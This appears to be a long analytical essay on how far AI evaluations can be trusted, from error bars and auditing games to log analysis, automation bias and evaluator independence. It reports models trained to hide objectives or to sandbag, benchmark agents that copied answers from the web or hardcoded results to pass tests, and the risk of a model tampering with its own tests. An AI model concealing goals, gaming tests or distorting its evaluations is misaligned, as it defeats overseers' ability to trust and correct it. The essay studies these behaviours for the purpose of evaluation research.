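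METR staff have disagreed about how to interpret a single figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each new line was as useful as an old one, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The result held in every economic model he tried, but he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. For instance, if AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase in useful work, and changing the economic model would not correct for this.

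### What error bars and specification curves can fix

Error bars show how much a score might change with a different sample of questions, but evaluators often make them too narrow by treating related questions as independent. Suppose a model gets 70% on a reading test with 200 questions. If the questions are independent, the standard error is about 3.2 points. But if there are ten questions on each of 20 passages, a model that misunderstands a passage may get several wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between results on questions about the same passage, the standard error is about 7.6 points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such groups could make standard errors on popular benchmarks more than three times as large.

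Even a correct error bar describes only the analysis that someone chose. Specification-curve analysis, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed, shows how much the result depends on that choice. Analysts list every combination of choices they consider defensible, run them all, and plot the results from lowest to highest, marking which choices produced each one. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds under most combinations or depends on a single assumption. A specification curve for METR's estimate would immediately show the effect of the assumption about task difficulty.

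People still have to decide which analyses are defensible. If analysts include 90 slightly different versions of one approach and 10 of another, most of the curve will reflect the first approach, even if the second is better. The share of analyses that agree is therefore not the probability that they are right. Preregistration (choosing an analysis before seeing the data) prevents people from picking a favourite result afterwards, but they can still choose a poor analysis.

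None of these methods can recover data that nobody collected. METR's second trial with programmers lost data because many of them would not work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also reports that METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and that its time records were unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once. Any analysis of the data would have had the same problems, so METR redesigned the experiment.

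## How do tools change what an evaluator sees?

The evidence evaluators can reach depends on their access to the model and the software they use to study it. The best direct test of this with people was an auditing game Anthropic ran in 2025, in which teams of researchers looked for a fault that the organisers had planted in a model.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, based the fault on mistakes made by reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. A model can learn to exploit these mistakes. The researchers invented a list of them, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on documents that described them. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes. It also began to exploit others that appeared only in the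 documents, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model through an API, and did not find it.

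The successful teams searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing itself, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. These methods work well together. If a feature is active both when the model adds chocolate to a recipe and when it processes text about reward models, an investigator knows what to search for in the training data.

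A team with only an API might notice the chocolate, but many objectives could explain a few odd habits, and the model had learned not to reveal which one was right. Lack of access is therefore the most likely reason the team failed, but it was only one team. If one of the four teams had been bound to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one.

The game may also exaggerate the value of training data, because the data included documents describing the mistakes that the model exploited. A developer whose model picked up a fault by accident might have no such documents to find. However, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a later game, in which access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

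### Tools that work alone but don't help the investigator

People can't play an auditing game again once they know the answer, so it's hard to compare many tools using human players. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models.

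The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a model judge decided whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of three unusual ways to prompt the model, which the investigator had to use by itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
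| The same three methods, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an investigator finds with it. One cause was that the investigator often didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue a piece of raw text, which often exposes what the model learned in training, the investigator never did so. The second model helped because it did this work automatically.

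Tools could also distract the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It found the model deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without summaries, but it found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

The investigator also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model clearly described how it grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

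Some tools greatly helped the investigator find particular faults. On models that learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 with the best prompting tools. But on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Models trained on documents were easier to audit, and the model in the game with human teams had learned partly from documents. These results suggest that a team could do well in such a game and still struggle to find a real fault.

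The percentages don't apply to people. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and stronger ones may use the tools better. The scoring was also generous, since a human team that reported ten possible faults, nine of them imaginary, would waste a lot of developer time. But people can also leave a tool unused or chase the leads it gives them, so a tool's success on its own is weak evidence that it will help evaluators.

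### Software for reading transcripts

Most evaluators spend more time reading transcripts than studying a model's internal activity. The simplest tool for this is a viewer, which shows the model's messages, its actions and their results in order. Keyword search is fast but literal, so a search for "password" will miss an agent that writes about "credentials".

Many evaluators now have a language model read the transcripts. In Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, the evaluator describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and a language model looks for it in thousands of transcripts. Other such tools include Inspect Scout and Apollo Research's Revealer. These tools can find behaviour that no keyword search would catch, but the evaluator still has to think of what to look for.

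Clustering helps when evaluators don't know what to ask. The software groups similar transcripts, and a person reads a few from each group. This method is good at showing common patterns but can hide rare ones. If five faulty transcripts sit in a group of 500 and a reader opens ten at random, the reader has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the five.

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) divides the work into recording what agents do, structuring the records, and searching them for patterns. Any stage can lose evidence of a fault, and later stages can't recover it. For example, *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that converts evaluation logs to a common format, scans them, and produces a report. The tool can represent only the activity of agents and their helpers that is recoverable from the original log. It also has a fixed 800-character limit on the text of a helper's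 task, so a long instruction may not appear in full. Someone who reads only the report can't easily notice what is missing.

### When the logs overturned the scores

Reading logs can show that a score is wrong even when the scoring program worked as intended. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares AI agents on nine benchmarks. The researchers used a tool called Docent to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, which covered scientific programming, reproducing published research and questions about the web.

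In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's own answers online. In others, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Some low scores were misleading too. On one benchmark, agents were supposed to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find it, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained in the answer field why they had no answer, which lowered their scores. Agents also met at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser, in about 40% of failed tasks, though the obstacle may not have caused the failure.

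The most serious discovery was in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which an agent that did nothing had scored 38%. Its official code included a scaffold that showed agents some worked examples, and the log analysis showed that these contained real questions from the benchmark. The researchers had already finished their runs with this scaffold and had to exclude the results.

They checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged. This shows how many of the flags were right but not how many faults Docent missed, so the eight cases are best treated as a minimum.

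In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later examined the airline section of τ-bench more closely. They began with tasks that agents almost never passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used two models to judge from the logs whether each answer should have counted as correct, then checked every question by hand.

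Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The original measure was the share of tasks that an agent would get right five times out of five. When the researchers left out the flawed tasks, the average across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks, so something was clearly wrong with those tasks. But the agents may not have been twice as good as people had thought, because correct versions of the excluded tasks might have been harder than the rest. Like METR's check of failed runs, this search was more likely to find tasks that wrongly fail an agent than tasks that wrongly pass one.

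The logs also revealed differences between agents that their scores didn't show. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 tasks in which a simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar scores, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that evaluators should always analyse logs. Some of the co-authors work for the organisations behind Docent, Scout and Revealer, so they have an interest in that conclusion. However, other researchers had independently found many of the errors that the paper reports in τ-bench.

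### Judging after the machine has judged

Tools that flag transcripts also give readers a verdict before they have formed their own. This can cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict, or the lack of a flag, without enough checking. Readers who do check may still be pulled towards the machine's verdict by anchoring, which also affected Bing's judges.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the timing of AI advice affects people's judgement. In two experiments, people judged whether defendants were guilty of various crimes. Some saw advice from what they believed was an AI system before making a judgement, and others saw it only afterwards. Wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. The participants were not judges and the cases were invented, but grading a transcript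 with a model's verdict beside it is a similar task.

Radiologists have used computer aids for much longer than AI evaluators have. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

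Results from real screening programmes have changed as the software has changed. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) found that radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers in about 500,000 American mammograms they read with an older kind of detection software, and 87.3% in 130,000 they read without it, so the software gave no visible benefit. But in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) found that screening with modern AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

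Automation bias can exist whether a tool improves or worsens the overall result. Suppose readers find 60% of faults unaided. With software, they confirm 95% of the faults it marks, but they look less carefully elsewhere and catch only 20% of those it doesn't mark. If the software marks 80% of the faults, they find 80% in total, much better than the 60% they found unaided. If it marks only 40%, they find 50%, which is worse. A tool that marks enough of the faults can therefore improve the overall result even though it makes people less likely to notice what it misses.

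The balance is hardest to judge for new kinds of fault, where a monitor may flag very few cases and its users may trust it as much as they do for familiar ones. People also become less vigilant when a monitor leaves them little to find.

### Labels that flatter the model

A language model's suggestions can also distort the human labels that evaluators use to judge models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, where several answers can be reasonable. Some annotators saw labels suggested by a language model and others worked alone.

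The suggested labels didn't make annotators faster, but did make them more confident. Annotators often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of answers. When the researchers scored language models against these annotators' labels, the models did significantly better than they did against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

A model's suggested labels can sway annotators without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose 60% of people would call a message rude and 40% would not, so either label is defensible. If annotators see the model's suggestion of "not rude" and half of those who would have said "rude" accept it, only 30% will still say "rude". The model's label will then seem to match the majority view. Human review of a model's labels is therefore a weak check on that model unless at least some of the reviewers label the items without seeing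 its answers.

### Are model judges worse than people?

Evaluators usually check a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, as the international institutes did in their joint exercise. This treats the human answer as correct, but people also make mistakes. If people get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong, a perfect judge will agree with them only 90% of the time. A judge that is also wrong 10% of the time will agree with them on 82% of labels if its errors are independent of theirs, and on 100% if it makes the same mistakes.

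A fairer test uses errors that the researchers already know about. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code written by a model and record them. Language models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated as flawless.

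The models also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and raised fewer false alarms. The experiment used models that are now very old, so current ones would probably do better. An inserted bug may be easier to recognise than a natural one, and checking code is easier than judging, for example, whether a model is being manipulative.

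People still seem to have an advantage on questions that depend more on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest tests of public models. One test asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Such a task has no answer key, so somebody's judgement has to serve as the standard, which may favour human graders.

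Model judges can also share weaknesses with the models they grade. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to rate it higher than other text, even when people considered the two equally good. Human graders may share a bias too, but a developer that uses one model to grade thousands of answers will apply the same bias to all of them.

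Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. This is their reply to the objection that using a model to read logs only moves the problem, because somebody then has to evaluate that model. Their argument is plausible for a clear behaviour, such as deleting a database, but less so for a fault that nobody has described. They also advise evaluators to test the judge model against human labels on transcripts that were not used to write its instructions. This guards against instructions that fit only the examples their writer had seen, which is a risk if the writer's criteria drifted while reading those examples.

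How accurate a judge must be depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find a few rare, serious incidents, Kirgis and colleagues recommend minimising misses, because people can check the flags by hand. If the aim is to estimate how common a behaviour is, false alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose a judge catches 95% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, it will flag about 95 cheating runs and 495 honest ones. A person could check all 590, but an evaluator who published the raw count would make cheating look nearly six times as common as it is.

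### When a model helps to build its own test

Developers also use models to write and repair tests. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to debug its own tests and analyse the results, and acknowledged a risk that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure its capabilities. Anthropic also warned that teams with tight deadlines may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

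Anthropic thought the risk was small for Claude Opus 4.6 because it considered models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

The second reason could be criticised as circular, because a lack of evidence from the tests would mean little if the model had tampered with them. The reasoning is not completely circular, though, because Anthropic also drew on reports from staff who had used the model, studies of its internal activity, and tests by outside organisations. A model would have had to distort all of this evidence or mislead the people interpreting it. But Anthropic did not say which tests the model had worked on or how closely people had checked its changes, so readers can't judge how much of the evidence was independent. Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and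 developing ways to reduce it.

An ordinary mistake is probably more likely than sabotage. Suppose a grading program rejects some correct answers because of their format, and a model fixes this by making the program accept any answer that contains the right number. The failed runs now pass and the score rises, so the repair looks successful to a hurried engineer. But the program may also accept a wrong answer that happens to mention that number. A person making the same change would cause the same error, but would be less likely to make a hundred such changes in a day.

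Designing a good test from scratch seems harder for models than repairing one. METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Although models can do many programming tasks that would take a skilled person days, this result suggests that people still have to decide what is worth testing.

However, the models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings are hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar and still not be worth running. METR's researchers were also judging work in their own speciality, where they have strong views about what is needed, and evaluators at another organisation might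 have found some of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks like this, where nobody can check the answer automatically.

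## Does it matter who pays the evaluator and who can edit the report?

When nobody can check a result automatically, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator who depends on the developer for money, access or permission to publish has a reason to judge leniently. Auditors of accounts, food and factories have long had the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. The best experiment on whether this conflict matters took place in Gujarat, India.

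### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that was strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and even the average price was well below the cost of a proper audit at most plants. Auditors therefore probably often skipped some measurements.

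In a two-year experiment with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose half of 473 plants for a new system. These plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks, in unannounced visits called back-checks. From the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings agreed with the back-checks.

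Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being back-checked. A single false reading would probably go unchecked, but if the checks were independent, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one checked.

Back-checks at a sample of the other plants showed that auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Under the new system the share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system removed 50% to 70% of that gap.

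Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest auditors happening to be assigned to plants in the new system.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that the plants had also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the dirtiest among them reduced their emissions. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose if auditors reported their emissions accurately.

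### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment is strong evidence that the new system as a whole worked, but plants got all four changes or none, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors may have become honest because the plant could no longer dismiss them, because they feared the back-checks, or because they wanted to keep a job that now paid properly. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped separately, but it is weaker because they introduced the link for every auditor in the new system at the same time.

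Some changes may work only in combination. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Testing every combination of four changes would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each.

This limits what AI developers can learn from the experiment. If a developer paid into a common fund but still picked its own evaluator, and nobody repeated the evaluator's tests, it would have adopted only one of the four changes. The Gujarat results give no estimate of what that change would achieve on its own.

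The comparison is imperfect in other ways. Someone else can repeat a pollution measurement and check it against a legal limit. No similar limit exists for the risk that a company will lose control of its AI, and two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Many of the Gujarat auditors also reported false figures, but there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this.

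### Can auditors be biased without knowing it?

Max Bazerman, Don Moore, George Loewenstein and colleagues have argued since the 1990s that unconscious bias is a bigger problem in auditing than deliberate lying. In their view, people who would benefit from a certain conclusion give more weight to the evidence for it, while sincerely believing they are being fair. The risk is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in company accounts. Threatening to punish dishonest auditors would then do little good, because biased auditors don't think they are being dishonest.

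In one experiment, 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous sets of accounts. Some imagined that the audited company had hired them, and others imagined that a different company had. Those who imagined working for the audited company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules, although no client existed and nobody stood to gain.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) later tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. Participants assigned to one side of a business deal estimated a company's value in that side's favour, even when the estimates were private and they earned more for being accurate. If they had been exaggerating on purpose, they should have corrected for it in these private estimates.

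Critics have questioned how far this applies to real auditors. In an experiment by King (2002), the bias disappeared when people playing auditors belonged to a group with its own norms, much as professional auditors do. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that auditors who earned more in fees for other services from American companies in financial trouble were less willing to warn that those companies might fail. Economists have also argued that a large audit firm would be foolish to risk its reputation for one client, though Arthur Andersen took that risk with the energy company Enron and collapsed in 2002.

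The companies in the study of fees all paid their own auditors, so the study compares larger and smaller payments but provides little evidence about what would happen if someone else paid.

In the Gujarat experiment, the same auditors reported differently when the rules changed, which suggests that incentives matter more than Bazerman and colleagues' strongest claims imply. The experiment doesn't refute those claims, because random assignment also made auditors less attached to the plants, and measuring smoke leaves less room for interpretation than judging accounts. AI evaluation is often closer to accounting in this respect. Deciding whether an odd transcript shows deception or confusion, for example, leaves plenty of room for unconscious bias.

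### Who pays AI evaluators?

No published experiment seems to have varied who pays an AI evaluator. The evidence comes from other fields and from what evaluators and developers disclose about their arrangements.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny. But Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR says on its home page that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens support METR by saving it money, but unlike a fee, they don't give it a profit to protect.

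Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which will work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly, although the company thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or government funding, neither of which exists yet.

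Stanciuc notes that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A serious finding against Claude could therefore embarrass Accenture as well as Anthropic, which pays it. But Accenture is a very large firm with many other clients, and could probably afford to lose this one. The loss might be harder for Faculty, the specialist AI business within Accenture that leads the work.

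This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where the plant chose and paid the auditor. Anthropic's openness about the problem is helpful, but disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

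### What METR gave up for access

METR's disclosures suggest that an evaluator can come under pressure without taking a fee. In May 2026 it published the results of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had given it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way.

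Any company could withdraw before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If the company with the weakest safeguards left, the industry would look safer even though every statement about the remaining companies was true.

METR also set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

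That is a reasonable test for any claim, and a careful evaluator would probably have cut some of these anyway. But METR mentions only unflattering claims. If it kept flattering ones of the same quality, the report would lean towards the companies, much as Anthropic's survey did when the company questioned only the people who had answered yes. METR stands by its conclusions and gave readers far more information about these pressures than most evaluators do.

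A commenter on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation. This is plausible while testing is voluntary. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, so it couldn't avoid a bad report by refusing to take part.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and isn't meaningfully independent. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

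Research by Bazerman and colleagues partly supports the worry about friendships, since it found that merely being affiliated with one side affected people's judgement. But few people know enough to assess these models, and many of them have worked or studied together. A rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave some evaluations with no one competent to do them.

METR has also criticised a company it depends on. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of its models automating research was very low. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

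METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommends reading the original review. Someone who read only the updated one could easily have missed how weak the report initially was.

### From approval to redaction

Companies' control over what METR publishes has changed. The table compares three pieces of work.

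| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report | Approval had changed no conclusions |
| METR's pilot with four companies, May 2026 | Each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently, but could not block the final report | It noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
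| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Which important evidence it could and could not discuss |

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. This is an improvement on needing approval, because a company with a veto can suppress an unwelcome report.

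But a company that can't block a conclusion may still be able to redact the evidence for it. In November, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended heavily on redacted material, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. According to Brinsa, METR said this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

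The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to make sense of it as a whole. Readers would only have to trust METR to copy a simple count correctly, but here they also have to trust its interpretation.

METR's access also had limits that no redaction notice would show. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR still got more access than it expected. METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

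A company can also leave much of the evidence out of a report without redacting anything, which gives readers no sign that it is missing. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see in full. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

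### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Wording can also keep readers from learning what a company believes. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, a doubling that would have reached the threshold in its safety policy. The private version of the report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup.

Anthropic had some justification for its wording. Brinsa reports that the private version also said the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Someone who believed this could honestly write that the company had not yet reached two.

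"Not yet" sounds more certain than the estimate behind it. If the estimate was 1.97, as METR calculated from one indicator, and its errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the true figure would have about a 46% chance of being above two. Even if Anthropic's doubts cut that to 30%, a reader would want to know about it. METR's preferred wording, "roughly two", conveys this uncertainty. A fact-checker would have passed either version, and only someone who had read the private report could tell that the public sentence left out something important.

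Anthropic used less confident language a few months later. According to Cotra, its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The change shows that a company can describe a similar position quite differently in documents with different readers and legal risks. It doesn't prove that the August wording was misleading, because it may reflect faster progress since the summer.

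### The case for keeping evidence private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show outside evaluators much more than it shows the public, and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company wants these evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

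Anthropic also says that evaluators need enough expertise to know how tests can go wrong, and that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic funds Accenture directly, which is hard to reconcile with financial independence. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

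The argument about access is strong. In the chain from the first section, a fault reaches the public only if evaluators see it and then report it. Suppose evaluators outside the company would see 40% of the important evidence and could publish 90% of that, so the public would get 36%. Evaluators inside might see 90% and could publish 60% of that, so the public would get 54%. But if redactions cut the share they could publish to 30%, the public would get only 27%, less than from the outside evaluators. Whether the public gains from accepting redactions in exchange for access depends on how much the company removes.

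Anthropic said its redactions in November were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", METR reports. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check, according to Brinsa. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster.

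If faster AI development is dangerous, keeping the methods secret may protect everyone, but it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration affected a given redaction. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Auditors can check accounts because accountants have settled what accounts should contain. Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, who investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

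She expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety methods, which they seldom share privately because of legal and competitive obstacles. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid development than employees do, could form their own views. The public could judge the evaluators, because a careless or overly friendly one would have to show its work.

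Her last point is the best answer to the conflicts of interest described above. Readers don't need to know whether friendship or free tokens influenced an evaluator if they can examine the evidence and reach their own conclusion. Cotra accepts that they would still have to trust the evaluator not to have invented or selectively omitted anything, and that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still believes a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

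Cotra works at METR, though she writes in a personal capacity, and public evidence would help METR's reputation if its work is good. But she is also arguing that METR should expose itself to more criticism, which makes self-interest a less convincing explanation for her position.

Anthropic and Cotra disagree most directly about competitors. Cotra wants companies to publish enough detail for others to copy their safety methods, while Anthropic removes details that might help others move faster. These aims conflict less for some kinds of evidence than others. Describing how an agent got past a company's monitoring would probably do little to speed up a competitor's research, although it might help someone else evade the monitor. Evidence about how AI speeds up research is much harder to separate from instructions for speeding it up. METR's November assessment was therefore one of the hardest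 cases for transparency, and a similar share of redactions would be harder to justify in a report on monitoring.

### Pressure on a developer's own staff

Most evaluators work for the company whose models they test. They may own shares in it, and their managers decide their pay and promotion. This gives them at least as much reason to be lenient as an outside auditor has, but the public evidence about how it affects their work is mostly individual accounts.

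In the clearest documented case, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. For some people, the shares were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the terms.

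The agreements could have kept a former evaluator from telling the public about a fault that the company had left out of its reports. They aren't evidence that anyone changed a test result. Nobody outside the company can know how many people stayed silent because of them, since those people were the least likely to say so.

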